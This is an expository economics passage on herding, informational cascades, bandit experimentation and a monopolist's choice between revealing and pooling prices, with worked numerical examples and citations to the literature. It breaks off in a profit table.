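# Experimentation and exploitation in reputation games: how a patient seller values information

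## The seller, the buyers and what the public record reveals

A reputation game is an economic model in which one long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived players, who judge the long-lived player by the record so far. Here the long-lived player is a seller, and the others are buyers who each come to the market once. The seller and the buyers may all be uncertain how good the product is. Each buyer knows a little about it and can also see what earlier buyers did, so the seller's choice of price (or, in some versions, quality) affects both her current profit and how much later buyers can learn. Experimentation means giving up some current profit to choose an action for what it will reveal, and exploitation means choosing whatever earns most given current beliefs. The theory concerns how a seller who cares about the future should balance the two, and when she should stop experimenting.

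### The market

*Monopoly pricing in the binary herding model* (Bose, Orosel and colleagues, 2007) presents a simple version of the setting. A single seller offers identical units of a product. In every period a new buyer arrives, wants at most one unit, and then leaves for good. The product's value is the same for all buyers, either high or low. Neither the seller nor any buyer knows which, but they all start with the same prior probability that it is high. The calculations below use values of 1 and 0 and a production cost of zero.

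Each buyer also receives a private signal, either high or low, that imperfectly indicates quality and that nobody else sees. The signal is correct with probability α, the signal precision, which lies between one half (no better than a coin toss) and 1 (certainty). Given the true quality, buyers' signals are independent of one another. The seller posts a price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. The public record includes the price and the buyer's decision, but not the signal or the buyer's later satisfaction with the product.

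Each buyer in this model comes only once, so buyers don't act strategically. They buy if the expected value of the product, given the record and their private signal, is at least the price. Bose and colleagues assume that a buyer who is exactly indifferent buys. This doesn't matter for their seller, who could always lower the price slightly, but at a given price it changes the point at which buyers stop using their signals. To keep the model tractable, they also assume that the seller has no private information about quality. This assumption matters more because it rules out signalling, where buyers infer from a high price something that only the seller knows.

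### How beliefs move

The public belief, written λ, is the probability of high quality that anyone would assign from the public record alone. It is easiest to follow in the form of odds, λ/(1−λ), so that a belief of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a belief of 0.7 means odds of 7/3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if quality is high ÷ probability of the evidence if quality is low).

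A high signal occurs with probability α when quality is high and 1−α when it is low. A public high signal multiplies the odds of high quality by the signal strength, z = α/(1−α), and a public low signal divides them by z. With α = 0.7, z is 7/3, or about 2.33. After any number of public signals, the odds equal the prior odds times z raised to the number of high signals minus the number of low ones, so one high and one low signal cancel in either order.

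The public sees purchases and refusals, but not buyers' signals. A purchase reveals a high signal if a buyer with a low signal would have refused at that price. If a buyer with either signal would have bought, the purchase reveals nothing and the odds don't change.

Suppose the current buyer's decision will reveal the signal. From the public's standpoint that signal is high with probability m = λα + (1−λ)(1−α). The belief then moves up to λα/m or, with probability 1−m, down to λ(1−α)/(1−m). Weighting each new belief by its probability gives

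m × λα/m + (1−m) × λ(1−α)/(1−m) = λα + λ(1−α) = λ.

The belief is a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its present value. For instance, when λ = 0.7 and α = 0.7, the belief rises to about 0.845 with probability 0.58 and falls to 0.5 with probability 0.42, so its expected value is still 0.7.

A seller who knows no more than the public therefore cannot raise her reputation on average through any pricing policy. A more revealing policy only spreads the possible future beliefs further apart, so any value the information has for her must come from the profits available at those beliefs. This property holds only for someone as uncertain as the public. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the expected next belief is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if the product is good, and 0.42 if it is bad. Revealed signals move the belief towards the truth on average, but an uninformed seller does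 not know which direction that is.

### What happens at a fixed price

Now hold the price at p for everyone. With values of 1 and 0, a buyer buys when the probability of high quality, after taking the private signal into account, is at least p. In odds, the hurdle is K = p/(1−p). Write r for the public odds. A buyer with a high signal has odds rz and a buyer with a low signal has odds r/z, which leaves three possibilities:

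- If r is below K/z, even a high signal does not lift the buyer over the hurdle, and nobody buys.
- If r is at least K/z but below Kz, a buyer with a high signal buys and a buyer with a low signal refuses, so that buyers follow their signals.
- If r is Kz or more, even a low signal leaves the buyer willing, and everybody buys.

Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina (2025), in *Endogenous Quality in Social Learning*, derive the same partition for a seller who chooses quality anew each period. They include the lower boundary, r = K/z, in the no-purchase region, but it belongs to the middle region if indifferent buyers buy.

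The public learns only in the middle region. In the outer two, buyers act alike whatever their signals, so their actions add no information to the public record. The next buyer faces the same price and public belief, and so makes the same choice. Economists call this an informational cascade, and nothing inside the model can end it while the price stays fixed.

If the prior belief is one half, α = 0.7 and the price is 0.5, the hurdle K is 1. Buyers then follow their signals when the public belief is at least 0.3 and below 0.7.

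| Decisions so far | Public belief | What the next buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Follows the signal |
| Purchase | 0.70 | Buys whatever the signal |
| Refusal | 0.30 | Follows the signal |
| Refusal, purchase | 0.50 | Follows the signal |
| Refusal, refusal | 0.155 | Refuses whatever the signal |

If the first buyer buys, the belief rises to 0.7. A second buyer with a low signal then has a belief of 0.5, is indifferent, and buys, so a single purchase starts a cascade. If the first buyer refuses, the belief falls to 0.3. A buyer with a high signal is again indifferent and buys, so buyers' choices still reveal their signals. A purchase at that point returns the belief to its starting value. A second refusal in a row lowers it to about 0.155, and the seller never sells at this price again.

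A refusal followed by a purchase has probability α(1−α) = 0.21 whatever the product's quality, and it restarts the process. A good product therefore ends in a buying cascade with probability 0.7/(1−0.21), or about 89%, and a bad product does so with probability 0.3/0.79, or about 38%. Averaged over good and bad products, the cascade is correct about 75% of the time. A single buyer relying on the private signal alone would be right 70% of the time, so an unlimited queue of buyers improves on one buyer by only about five percentage points, even though their combined signals would reveal the product's quality.

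### Where the idea came from

Three papers of 1992 introduced this kind of reasoning. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, tells it as a story about two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The prior odds favour A very slightly, 51 to 49. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals that B is better, but the one diner whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second diner infers the first one's signal, sees that it cancels their own, falls back on the prior and goes to A. A second diner with the opposite signal would have gone to A too, so this choice tells the third diner nothing, and all 100 end up in the worse restaurant. Had the second diner followed the signal for B, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that the second diner does to the rest a herd externality. (The formal model in the paper differs from the story: its decision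 makers search for a single correct option along a line, and some of them have no signal at all.)

The fixed-price example above is close to the one in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), where people decide in turn whether to adopt a behaviour that costs one half and is worth 0 or 1. The main difference is that an indifferent person tosses a coin, so a cascade needs two more adoptions than rejections, or the reverse. Their formula for the chance of a correct cascade also gives about 75% at a precision of 0.7. The rule for ties therefore changes which mistakes buyers make but not their average accuracy, since buying when indifferent leads to more purchases of bad products and fewer rejections of good ones. They also prove that, in a more general model with any finite number of signal values, the probability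 that a cascade has started approaches one as more people decide. The proof assumes two mild conditions, that higher signals are better news and that nobody who knew the true value would be indifferent.

The public learns much less from seeing actions than it would from seeing signals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), compares the two cases. If each person could see all earlier signals, the public belief would come arbitrarily close to the truth. When people see only earlier actions, they get less than half of the possible gain in accuracy over relying on their own signals, however precise those signals are.

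Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little information. In the example, purchases from the second onward carry no information, so after ten thousand of them the belief is still 0.7, right on the boundary. The slightest public bad news would make buyers with low signals refuse again. The refusal cascade is sturdier, since ending it takes public good news at least as strong as one high signal.

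### Adding up profits over time

To compare one price with another, the seller has to add up profits that arrive at different dates. She weights them using the discount factor δ, which is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, so profit two periods ahead has weight δ², and so on. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, give two equivalent interpretations of δ. Either the seller cares less about later profits, or she cares about them equally but the game ends after any given period with probability 1−δ.

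A profit of 1 in every period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ) today. This sum serves as the seller's effective horizon. If δ is the probability that the market continues for another period, the sum is also the number of periods she can expect the market to last. It is 2 periods at δ = 0.5, 20 at δ = 0.95 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Profits beyond the horizon still count. At δ = 0.95, about 36% of the total weight falls after the twentieth period. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses "effective horizon" for the number of periods it takes to reach half the total weight, about 13.5 at δ = 0.95, and calls 1/(1−δ) the quasi-horizon.

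The more a seller values future profit, the more money she can sensibly give up today for information. Suppose learning costs her 0.1 today and raises expected profit by a constant amount in every later period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the later periods together count for as much as today, so the gain must exceed 0.1 per period. At δ = 0.95, they count for 19 times as much as today, so a gain of just over 0.005 per period is enough.

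Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, added a seller to this setting. A company makes an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, and investors decide one after another whether to buy. The issuer must set a single price for all of them. In Welch's model, the issuer does best by setting the price so low that even an investor with a low signal buys, which starts a cascade at once and removes any risk that the offering fails.

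The running example shows that this conclusion depends on how good the signals are. At a belief of one half and α = 0.7, everybody buys at a price of 0.3, so with δ = 0.95 the seller earns 0.3 × 20 = 6. A price of 0.5 is a gamble. Let W be her expected discounted profit at the start and W′ her expected discounted profit after one refusal. A first purchase is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and has probability one half, so W = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.95 × W′. After a refusal, a purchase has probability 0.42 and returns the market to the start, so W′ = 0.42 × (0.5 + 0.95 × W). Solving the two equations gives W of about 6.3, so the gamble earns slightly more on average, even though it ends in permanent failure more than a third of the time.

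With noisier signals, at α = 0.6, the ranking reverses. The price at which everybody buys is then 0.4, which earns 8, compared with about 6.5 at a price of 0.5. When signals carry little information, a buyer with a low signal values the product almost as highly as the average buyer, so the seller gives up little on price to be sure of selling. All these figures are for a seller who must commit to one price; a seller who can adjust the price in response to the record has more options.

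### Two meanings of reputation

So far the seller's reputation has been the public belief, a probability that the product is good. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, call this pure hidden information and illustrate it with the film *Gigli*. The film's quality is fixed, and its reputation is the probability that a viewer will enjoy it, which people revise as they hear from those who have seen it. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis contrast this with hidden action, where buyers already know what kind of seller they face and her reputation is how they expect her to behave. Many models combine the two.

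The value of information depends at least as much on whether the seller herself knows what buyers are trying to find out. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, contrasts two well-known models on this point. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns, nobody knows an employee's ability, including the employee. In George Mailath and Larry Samuelson's 2001 model, a firm knows whether it is competent but its customers do not, and Wolitzky considers this model "more of a true reputation model" for that reason.

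An uninformed seller learns from her own sales and expects her reputation to stay the same. If buyers' belief that the product is good starts at 0.5, a seller who knows it is good expects the next revealed signal to raise that belief to 0.58, while a seller who knows it is bad expects a fall to 0.42. The seller with the good product therefore wants buyers' signals revealed, while the seller with the bad product wants them hidden. Buyers can work this out, so a choice of price or quality may itself become evidence about the seller. In models with an informed seller, reputation is a belief about the seller's type, and buyers often allow for the possibility that she is a commitment type, who always takes one fixed action, such as supplying high quality.

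## What information is worth to a decision-maker who looks ahead

Buyers who respond to prices complicate a seller's experiments. The trade-off between learning and earning is simpler for a single decision-maker who repeatedly chooses between actions whose payoffs depend on something she does not know. Economists and statisticians studied this problem well before the herding papers of 1992, and their work provides most of the tools for analyzing the seller's problem.

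### The Bellman equation

Let λ stand for her own probability that the unknown state of the world is good rather than bad. In each period she picks an action a, earns an expected payoff u(a, λ), observes a result and revises her belief to λ′ by Bayes' rule. Her past matters to her only through λ, so the most she can expect to earn from now on depends on λ alone. Call this amount V(λ). It satisfies

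V(λ) = max over a of { u(a, λ) + δ × E[V(λ′) | λ, a] }.

This is the Bellman equation. The term u(a, λ) is the current reward, and the other term is the continuation value, which is the discounted value of facing the same problem next period with a revised belief. V appears on both sides, but one can find it by repeated substitution, starting with the earnings of someone who never learns on the right-hand side, calculating the left-hand side, and substituting the result back in. The function converges to V as long as δ is below 1.

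An experiment that lowers the current reward is worthwhile when it raises the continuation value by more.

### Why information is worth having

Suppose the decision-maker commits to a plan that specifies what she will do first and after every possible run of results. The plan has some expected payoff G if the state is good and B if it is bad, so at belief λ it is worth λG + (1−λ)B, which is a straight line when plotted against λ. She can choose among all plans, so V(λ) is the height of the highest line at each λ. This makes V convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards.

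Her belief is a martingale, so a result spreads it out around its present value without moving the average. For a convex function, the average of V over the spread-out beliefs is at least V at their average:

E[V(λ′)] ≥ V(λ).

The value of the information is the gap between the two sides, discounted by δ. It is never negative, because she could always ignore what she learned. It is zero when V is a straight line over the range of beliefs the result might produce.

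Suppose a person decides once whether to adopt something that costs 0.5 and is worth 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise. Adopting earns λ − 0.5 on average and declining earns 0, so the expected payoff from the better choice is 0 up to λ = 0.5 and rises after that. At λ = 0.5, the person expects to earn 0 without further information. A free signal of precision 0.7 would move the belief to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. The person would then adopt in half of all cases and earn 0.2 on average in those cases, so the signal is worth 0.1. At λ = 0.9, a low signal would lower the belief only to 0.79. The person would adopt anyway, so the signal is worth nothing.

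The straight-line argument needs more care when buyers are present. A seller with a fixed list of prices sells different amounts at different public beliefs, so the value of the list need not be linear in λ.

### A safe option and a risky one

The simplest experimentation problem is the one-armed bandit. In each period, a decision-maker chooses between a safe option, which pays s, and a risky option, which is either good or bad. A good risky option pays 1 with probability g and 0 otherwise, while a bad one always pays 0. Suppose g is larger than s, so a good risky option pays more on average than the safe one. A single success proves that the risky option is good, and each failure makes the decision-maker more pessimistic about it.

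At some cut-off belief λ* she is indifferent between the safe option and one more trial. The trial costs her s − λ*g in expected payoff today. With probability λ*g it succeeds, and from tomorrow on she earns g − s more per period than the safe option would pay. If it fails, her belief drops below the cut-off and she quits. Indifference therefore requires

s − λ*g = λ*g × δ(g − s)/(1 − δ),

which has a tidy form in odds:

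λ*/(1 − λ*) = [s/(g − s)] × [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δg)].

The first bracket gives the odds at which the two options give the same expected payoff today, which is where someone who ignored the future would stop. The second bracket corrects for looking ahead. It equals 1 when δ = 0 and shrinks to 0 as δ approaches 1. In continuous time, the equations in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) yield the same form for a lone agent waiting for good news. The agent stops at today's break-even odds times r/(r + b), where r is the discount rate and b is the rate at which a good option produces breakthroughs.

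In this example, the safe option pays 0.25 and a good risky option succeeds half the time. A decision-maker with a discount factor of δ = 0 stops trying the risky option when their belief that it is good falls to 0.5. The table shows what happens at higher discount factors when the initial belief is 0.5.

| Discount factor | Cut-off belief | Failures in a row before she quits | Chance that she abandons a good option |
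|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.087 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 6 | 1.6% |

At δ = 0.95 and a belief of 0.087, the risky option has an expected payoff of only 0.043 today, against 0.25 for the safe one. A decision-maker who chooses the risky option gives up about 0.21 today for a 1-in-23 chance of an improvement worth 4.75. More patience lowers the cut-off but never brings it to zero, so she sometimes permanently abandons an option that is good.

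With several risky options the problem looks much harder, because she must decide what to try next as well as when to stop. In 1979 John Gittins found a rule that evaluates each option separately, provided that the options are independent, meaning that trying one reveals nothing about another. Each option gets an index, which is the sure payment per period that would leave her indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index. For the risky option above, at a belief of one half and δ = 0.95, the index is about 0.457, although the expected payoff is only 0.25. The difference is a premium for what a trial might reveal. A seller's prices are usually not independent, because a sale at one price is also evidence about demand at another.

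### Why an optimal experimenter may never learn the truth

A decision-maker who follows the best policy available to her can still abandon a good option, because she can end up with a false belief that she has no reason to test. Michael Rothschild found this in 1974 in a model of a monopolist who can charge one of two prices and does not know the probability of a sale at either. As Smith and Sørensen (2005) recount his result in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, the monopolist eventually settles on one price, and with positive probability it is the less profitable one. Sales at the chosen price show more and more exactly what that price earns, but not what the other would have earned.

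Learning can stop even when sales at each price give information about demand at every other price. In a 1984 model, Andrew McLennan let the monopolist choose from a continuous range of prices but allowed only two possible demand curves, both straight lines that cross. At the crossing price, a sale is equally likely under either curve, so the seller learns nothing about which one is true. Suppose, for example, that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.25 − 1.5p or 0.75 − 0.5p (over prices where both make sense), and that the seller thinks each curve is equally likely. The average probability of a sale is then 1 − p, so with no production cost the price with the highest expected revenue is 0.5, which is also where the curves cross. A seller who cares only about the current period therefore charges 0.5 forever and earns an average of 0.25 per period, although she could earn 0.26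 if she knew the first curve was true, or 0.28 if she knew the second was.

A patient seller might move away from the uninformative price of 0.5 to learn about demand. A small move sacrifices little profit but also yields little information, because both shrink with the square of the distance from 0.5. Whether she moves therefore depends on her discount factor and on how far apart the possible demand curves are. McLennan found that an optimising monopolist may well end up at the uninformative price.

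Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, put such cases into a general framework and prove that beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth. Learning can stop early at an action that is optimal under some uncertain belief and leaves that belief unchanged. With finitely many states and actions, such actions almost never exist because they require an exact coincidence, so learning is almost always complete. If an action's outcome probabilities differ even slightly between states, repeating it forever will tell the states apart without any loss of payoff.

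The one-armed bandit is one of those knife-edge cases, since its safe option pays exactly the same whether the risky one is good or bad. If the safe option instead paid off 25% of the time in one state and 26% in the other, the decision-maker would eventually discover the truth while choosing only the safe option. Smith and Sørensen point out that the general result doesn't apply to the two pricing models, because Rothschild allows a continuum of possible sale probabilities and McLennan allows a continuum of prices.

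When actions vary continuously, the shape of the payoff function matters too. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) study a decision-maker who searches for the action with the highest payoff, first without random noise and then with it. They find that whether she eventually earns the true maximum depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness. If the function is smooth, a small change in her action reveals the slope and barely changes her payoff, but if it has jumps or narrow spikes, she can miss the peak by trying only nearby actions.

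### How much ignorance costs a patient agent

Failing to learn everything matters less if she loses little by it. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the discounted average amount per period by which she earns less than she would if she knew the truth. In the bandit above, her regret at δ = 0.95 is 0.013 if the risky option is good, because she sometimes abandons it, and 0.046 if it is bad, because she wastes four periods on it. At δ = 0.99, these figures fall to 0.004 and 0.015. She tries a bad option for longer, but those trials take up a smaller share of her horizon.

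Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove a general result of this kind. As δ approaches 1, the regret of every optimal policy goes to zero uniformly over all possible truths, so the worst-case regret also goes to zero. An earlier result, which they trace to Aghion and colleagues, covered only the average regret under the agent's prior beliefs. That average can be small even when she does badly in cases she thought unlikely.

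The stronger result matters when the truth itself depends on how patient people are, because a guarantee for one fixed truth would not help there. Fudenberg and He describe commuters who choose between a road with a known delay of one half and a second road on which the probability of a full delay equals the share of commuters who use it. New commuters are pessimistic and expect that probability to be about three quarters. If their discount factor (which here includes the chance of leaving the population) is below one third, nobody ever tries the second road, so the true probability of a delay there is zero. As the discount factor approaches 1, half of the traffic moves to the second road, and the probability of a delay becomes one half.

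The first step of the proof compares the optimal policy with a crude one. Let H = 1/(1−δ) be the agent's horizon, and let the crude policy try every action m times and then stick with whichever had the best average. The agent loses at most an amount proportional to m during the trials. The error in the averages shrinks like 1/√m, so a wrong choice loses an amount proportional to H/√m over the whole horizon. Setting m near H^(2/3) makes the two losses similar, and the total loss per period is then proportional to 1/H^(1/3), which halves each time the horizon grows eightfold. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the crude one on average over the agent's beliefs.

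Extending the result from that average to each particular truth is harder and depends on the prior. Fudenberg and He require the prior's density to stay within fixed bounds relative to a standard family, the Dirichlet distributions, which includes the uniform distribution. With high probability, an agent with such a prior never rules out the neighbourhood of the truth. Choices that give up substantial payoff in reality then also do so by her own estimate, so an optimal policy cannot make many of them.

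Giving every possibility some weight is not enough. In one of their counterexamples, an agent puts 90% of her prior on the hypothesis that option A always pays one half and option B always pays 0, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over everything else. A does always pay one half, but B always pays 1. She chooses A forever, however patient she is. Any other payment from A would refute her pessimistic hypothesis without her having to try B, so she prefers to wait for one before trying B. No such payment ever comes, and every payment of one half makes her more confident that B is worthless. The prior in the simple bandit above also has lumps of probability, on "good" and "bad", so the theorem does not cover that bandit, although its regret does vanish.

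### A herd as one person's experiment

Rothschild's monopolist may settle on the wrong price, just as buyers in a cascade may settle on the wrong action. Smith and Sørensen make the parallel formal by showing that a line of people who each see a private signal and their predecessors' actions is mathematically the same as one person running an experiment.

Smith and Sørensen translate the herding model into the problem of a single experimenter who never sees the signals. If she saw them, she would have to forget each one and remember only her action, and no rational experimenter would throw away her data. Instead, in each period she writes down a rule, such as "buy if the signal is high, refuse if it is low", and hands it to a machine. The machine receives the signal and carries out the rule, and she observes only the resulting action. She therefore chooses rules, and the actions of the herding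 model become her data. She must not see the payoffs either, since they would give her extra evidence. Ordinary herding is the case in which her discount factor is 0, because each buyer cares only about the current purchase.

This translation also explains why herding models with only two states and two actions regularly end in false beliefs, even though Easley and Kiefer proved that learning is almost always complete when states and actions are finite. Smith and Sørensen answer that the experimenter chooses among infinitely many rules rather than a finite set of actions. The rules always include "buy whatever the signal", which reveals nothing in any state, and no small change in payoffs can make it informative.

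### A planner who cares about later buyers

Once herding is an experiment, one can ask what a patient experimenter would do. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, give the problem to a planner who maximises the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. The planner cannot see private signals any more than the public can, but can tell each person how to turn a signal into an action. At belief λ the planner's value v satisfies

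v(λ) = max over rules of Σ P(a) × [(1−δ) × u(a, λₐ) + δ × v(λₐ)],

where the sum runs over actions, P(a) is the probability that the rule produces action a, and λₐ is the public belief after people see it. The factor 1−δ turns total payoffs into an average per period.

A cascade set is a range of public beliefs at which the best rule ignores the private signal. Smith and colleagues prove that these sets shrink strictly as δ rises if private signals are bounded, meaning that no single signal can be arbitrarily strong. The sets around the beliefs 0 and 1 exist for every δ below 1. As δ approaches 1, the cascade sets shrink to those two points, and the probability of a herd on the wrong action goes to zero.

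Both halves of the result follow from comparing V with the payoff from never learning again. The two are equal at exactly the beliefs where learning has stopped. Greater patience raises V wherever there is still something to learn, so learning stops at fewer beliefs. Near certainty, however, one bounded signal hardly moves the belief. Following a contrary signal substantially lowers today's expected payoff, while the information could change someone's decision only after a long and improbable run of further contrary signals.

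The adoption problem with a cost of one half shows how large the effect is. With two actions and symmetric high and low signals, Smith and colleagues note that the efficient plan is for everyone to follow their own signal until the belief enters a cascade set. The remaining step is to calculate how large a lead one kind of signal must have before the planner lets a herd begin. The figures below assume a signal precision of 0.7 and an initial belief of one half.

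| Planner's discount factor | Lead at which the herd begins | Probability that the herd is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 signals | 84.5% |
| 0.95 | 4 signals | 96.7% |
| 0.99 | 6 signals | 99.4% |

Self-interested buyers facing a fixed price of 0.5 ended in the right cascade only about 75% of the time. The planner improves on this by asking some people in the queue to make a choice that is less likely to be right. With a lead of three signals, a person who joins the majority is right with probability 0.93, compared with 0.7 for following their own signal. A planner with δ = 0.95 still asks that person to follow their own signal.

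Self-interested people start herding too soon, but even a planner who cares about everyone eventually lets them herd, and some of those herds settle on the wrong action. These results support a narrower claim than the one economists often make, that herds are a market failure. Smith and Sørensen attribute the remaining errors to coarse actions, since people who can only buy or refuse cannot pass on everything they know. Banerjee suggested hiding early choices so that the first people in line act on their own signals. The planner could imitate that policy by choosing suitable rules, but in general it wastes information that people could have used.

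### Leaning against the crowd

When signals vary continuously, the planner also changes behaviour at beliefs where people still use their signals. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a professor and a student who each choose between a low-brow and a high-brow research topic, only one of which is in fashion. A correct choice pays 1 and a wrong one pays −1. The professor chooses first, and the student sees the choice. Each has a private signal that can be very strong evidence for the low-brow topic but can at most double the odds that the high-brow topic is in fashion.

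A selfish professor picks the high-brow topic when it is more likely than not to be in fashion. If the initial probability that it is in fashion is below one third, even the best signal cannot raise it to one half, so the professor always picks the low-brow topic and the student learns nothing. A professor who cares only about the student ignores the signal over a smaller range, up to a probability of one fifth. Just above one fifth, this professor picks the high-brow topic only after the most favourable signals. Seeing that choice nearly doubles the student's odds that the topic is in fashion and raises the student's belief to about one third, where the student's own signal starts to matter.

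The altruistic professor's standard of proof also depends on the initial belief. When the high-brow topic has an initial probability of 0.2, the professor chooses it once the signal raises that probability to 0.33. The threshold is 0.42 when the initial probability is 0.5, and 0.47 when it is 0.8. A selfish professor always uses 0.5. Smith and colleagues call this pattern contrarian because the standard of proof for an action should be higher when the state it suits already seems likely. Successors learn more from an unpopular action because it is more surprising, so the planner wants people to take it more readily than they would if they considered only their own benefit.

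The general result needs signals for which people who start out more optimistic also end up more optimistic after seeing the same action. Common continuous distributions satisfy this condition, but binary signals violate it. In the fixed-price example, a purchase lifts a belief just below 0.7 to almost 0.845 but leaves a belief of exactly 0.7 unchanged. When the condition holds, self-interested people can be in a cascade from the start but cannot enter one later. Their beliefs only move gradually towards the edge of the cascade set. The sudden cascades in the binary examples therefore depend on the coarse signals, but the planner's shrinking cascade sets do not.

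Getting selfish people to follow the planner's rules requires payments. Each person should receive the value of their action's effect on later people's prospects, but that value depends on the unknown state. Smith and colleagues therefore base the payments on the next person's action, which is evidence about the state because that person has an independent signal. With two actions, in the normal case where better news leads to the higher action, the scheme pays a person more if the successor makes the same choice, provided the belief stays outside the cascade sets both before and after the person acts. They compare the scheme to the way academia rewards researchers for citations.

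### Waiting for others to experiment

Long-lived agents, unlike one-time buyers, can later use what they learn, but they may prefer to let others do the experimenting. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, study several agents who face the same bandit and can watch each other's trials. Information is then a public good, and each agent is tempted to free-ride. Bolton and Harris also identify an opposing encouragement effect. An agent has an additional reason to experiment today if the trial might persuade others to experiment tomorrow.

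Hörner and Skrzypacz show how the two effects apply at different beliefs in a version where the only uncertainty is when decisive news will arrive. Suppose everyone else uses the cut-off that a lone agent would use. Just above that cut-off, the others are experimenting, so an agent does better to play safe and watch. Just below it, nobody else is experimenting, but one agent who persists can sometimes change that. If the absence of news makes people more optimistic, as it does when a bad option would have caused a visible breakdown, that agent can raise the shared belief above the cut-off, and the others then start experimenting too.

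In the earlier bandit, the absence of news makes agents more pessimistic. The encouragement effect disappears because a failure only makes the others less willing to try. Two agents who shared their results and maximised their joint payoff would count a success twice. At δ = 0.95, they would keep experimenting until their belief fell to about 0.048, which allows five failures between them from a starting belief of one half. Two selfish agents stop at 0.087, the same cut-off as for one agent alone, and so give up after four failures.

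The damage from free-riding depends partly on which strategies the model allows. The inefficiency result assumes Markov strategies, in which behaviour depends only on the current belief. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady also let behaviour depend on the past, so agents can respond to someone who shirks. They prove that fully efficient equilibria then exist whenever payoffs include the kind of continuous random noise that Bolton and Harris assume.

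A lone seller has no one to free-ride on, and a more accurate public record can raise her later profits, so she has a reason to pay for experiments that no single buyer would make. Unlike the planner, she counts only the benefit she can collect through the price, so she may stop experimenting at different beliefs than the planner would.

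## Pricing as an experiment: one price reveals, the other sells to everyone

Welch's issuer had to choose one price for all investors. Most sellers can change their price after seeing whether the last customer bought, so every price they post is an experiment as well as an offer. Ottaviani studied such a monopolist in *Monopoly Pricing with Social Learning*, and Bose, Orosel and Vesterlund (2001) independently developed a similar model in *Optimal Pricing and Endogenous Herding*. The four economists then wrote *Dynamic monopoly pricing and herding* together (Bose, Orosel and colleagues, 2006), which allows buyers' signals to take any finite number of values. The 2008 paper by Bose and colleagues, whose market the running example follows, has only two signal values and can therefore give the seller's best price at every public belief.

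Later buyers need to see past prices as well as past decisions, because a purchase at a high price is better news than a purchase at a low one. (If the seller can hide her prices, the results change considerably.)

### Only two prices are worth charging

As before, a high signal has probability m and raises a buyer's belief from λ to λ⁺ = λα/m, while a low signal lowers it to λ⁻ = λ(1−α)/(1−m). If the product is worth 1 or 0, these beliefs are also the most that the buyer will pay. The revealing price, λ⁺, is the highest price that a buyer with a high signal accepts. A buyer with a low signal refuses it, so a sale occurs with probability m and the buyer's decision reveals the signal to everyone. The pooling price, λ⁻, is the highest price that both kinds of buyer accept. It always produces a sale, so nobody learns anything from the buyer's decision.

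At a belief of 0.5 and a precision of 0.7, the revealing price is 0.7 and the pooling price is 0.3. A price of 0.5 would sell only to buyers with high signals, just as 0.7 does, so it has the same chance of a sale and reveals the same information. But it earns 0.25 on average instead of 0.35, and the buyer keeps the difference. Any other price between 0.3 and 0.7 also earns less than 0.7 without revealing more. A price below 0.3 sells to everyone but earns less than 0.3 would. A price above 0.7 sells to nobody, which makes sense only for a seller who wants to leave the market.

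One of these wasteful prices is important in the theory of financial markets. *The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning* (2019) describes a 1998 model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky in which the price always equals the product's expected value given the public record. Traders with high signals then want to buy and traders with low signals want to sell, so their actions keep revealing information and no cascade starts. Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this result to competition between the dealers who set the prices. A monopolist could use the same rule and keep her buyers learning forever, but she would earn more by charging the revealing price, which produces the same information and leaves the buyer no surplus.

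In the running example, the possible beliefs are 0.155, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.845, 0.927 and so on, and one signal moves a belief one step up or down. The revealing price is always one step above the current public belief, and the pooling price is one step below it. After a sale at the revealing price, the public belief therefore equals the price the buyer just paid.

With more than two possible signals, a price can reveal part of the information rather than all or none of it. If signals can be low, middling or high, one price might separate the high signals from the other two, while a lower price separates the low signals from the rest. In general, neither price is more informative than the other for every purpose. The 2006 paper shows that a price that reveals information still maximises future profit, and that the seller almost always ends up either selling to everyone at a fixed price or leaving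 the market. It doesn't fully describe the prices she charges before then.

### What each price earns today

With no production cost, the expected profit from the revealing price is the probability of a sale times the price:

m × λ⁺ = αλ.

At the revealing price, the seller takes all of the value that buyers with high signals expect. The product is worth something only if it is good, which has probability λ, and the buyer of a good product sees a high signal with probability α. Expected profit is therefore αλ, which rises in a straight line from 0 to α as the belief λ goes from 0 to 1. The pooling price always sells, so its profit equals the price, λ⁻, which follows a convex curve from 0 to 1.

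| Public belief | Revealing price | Chance of a sale | Profit today from revealing | Profit today from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 0.300 | 36% | 0.109 | 0.073 |
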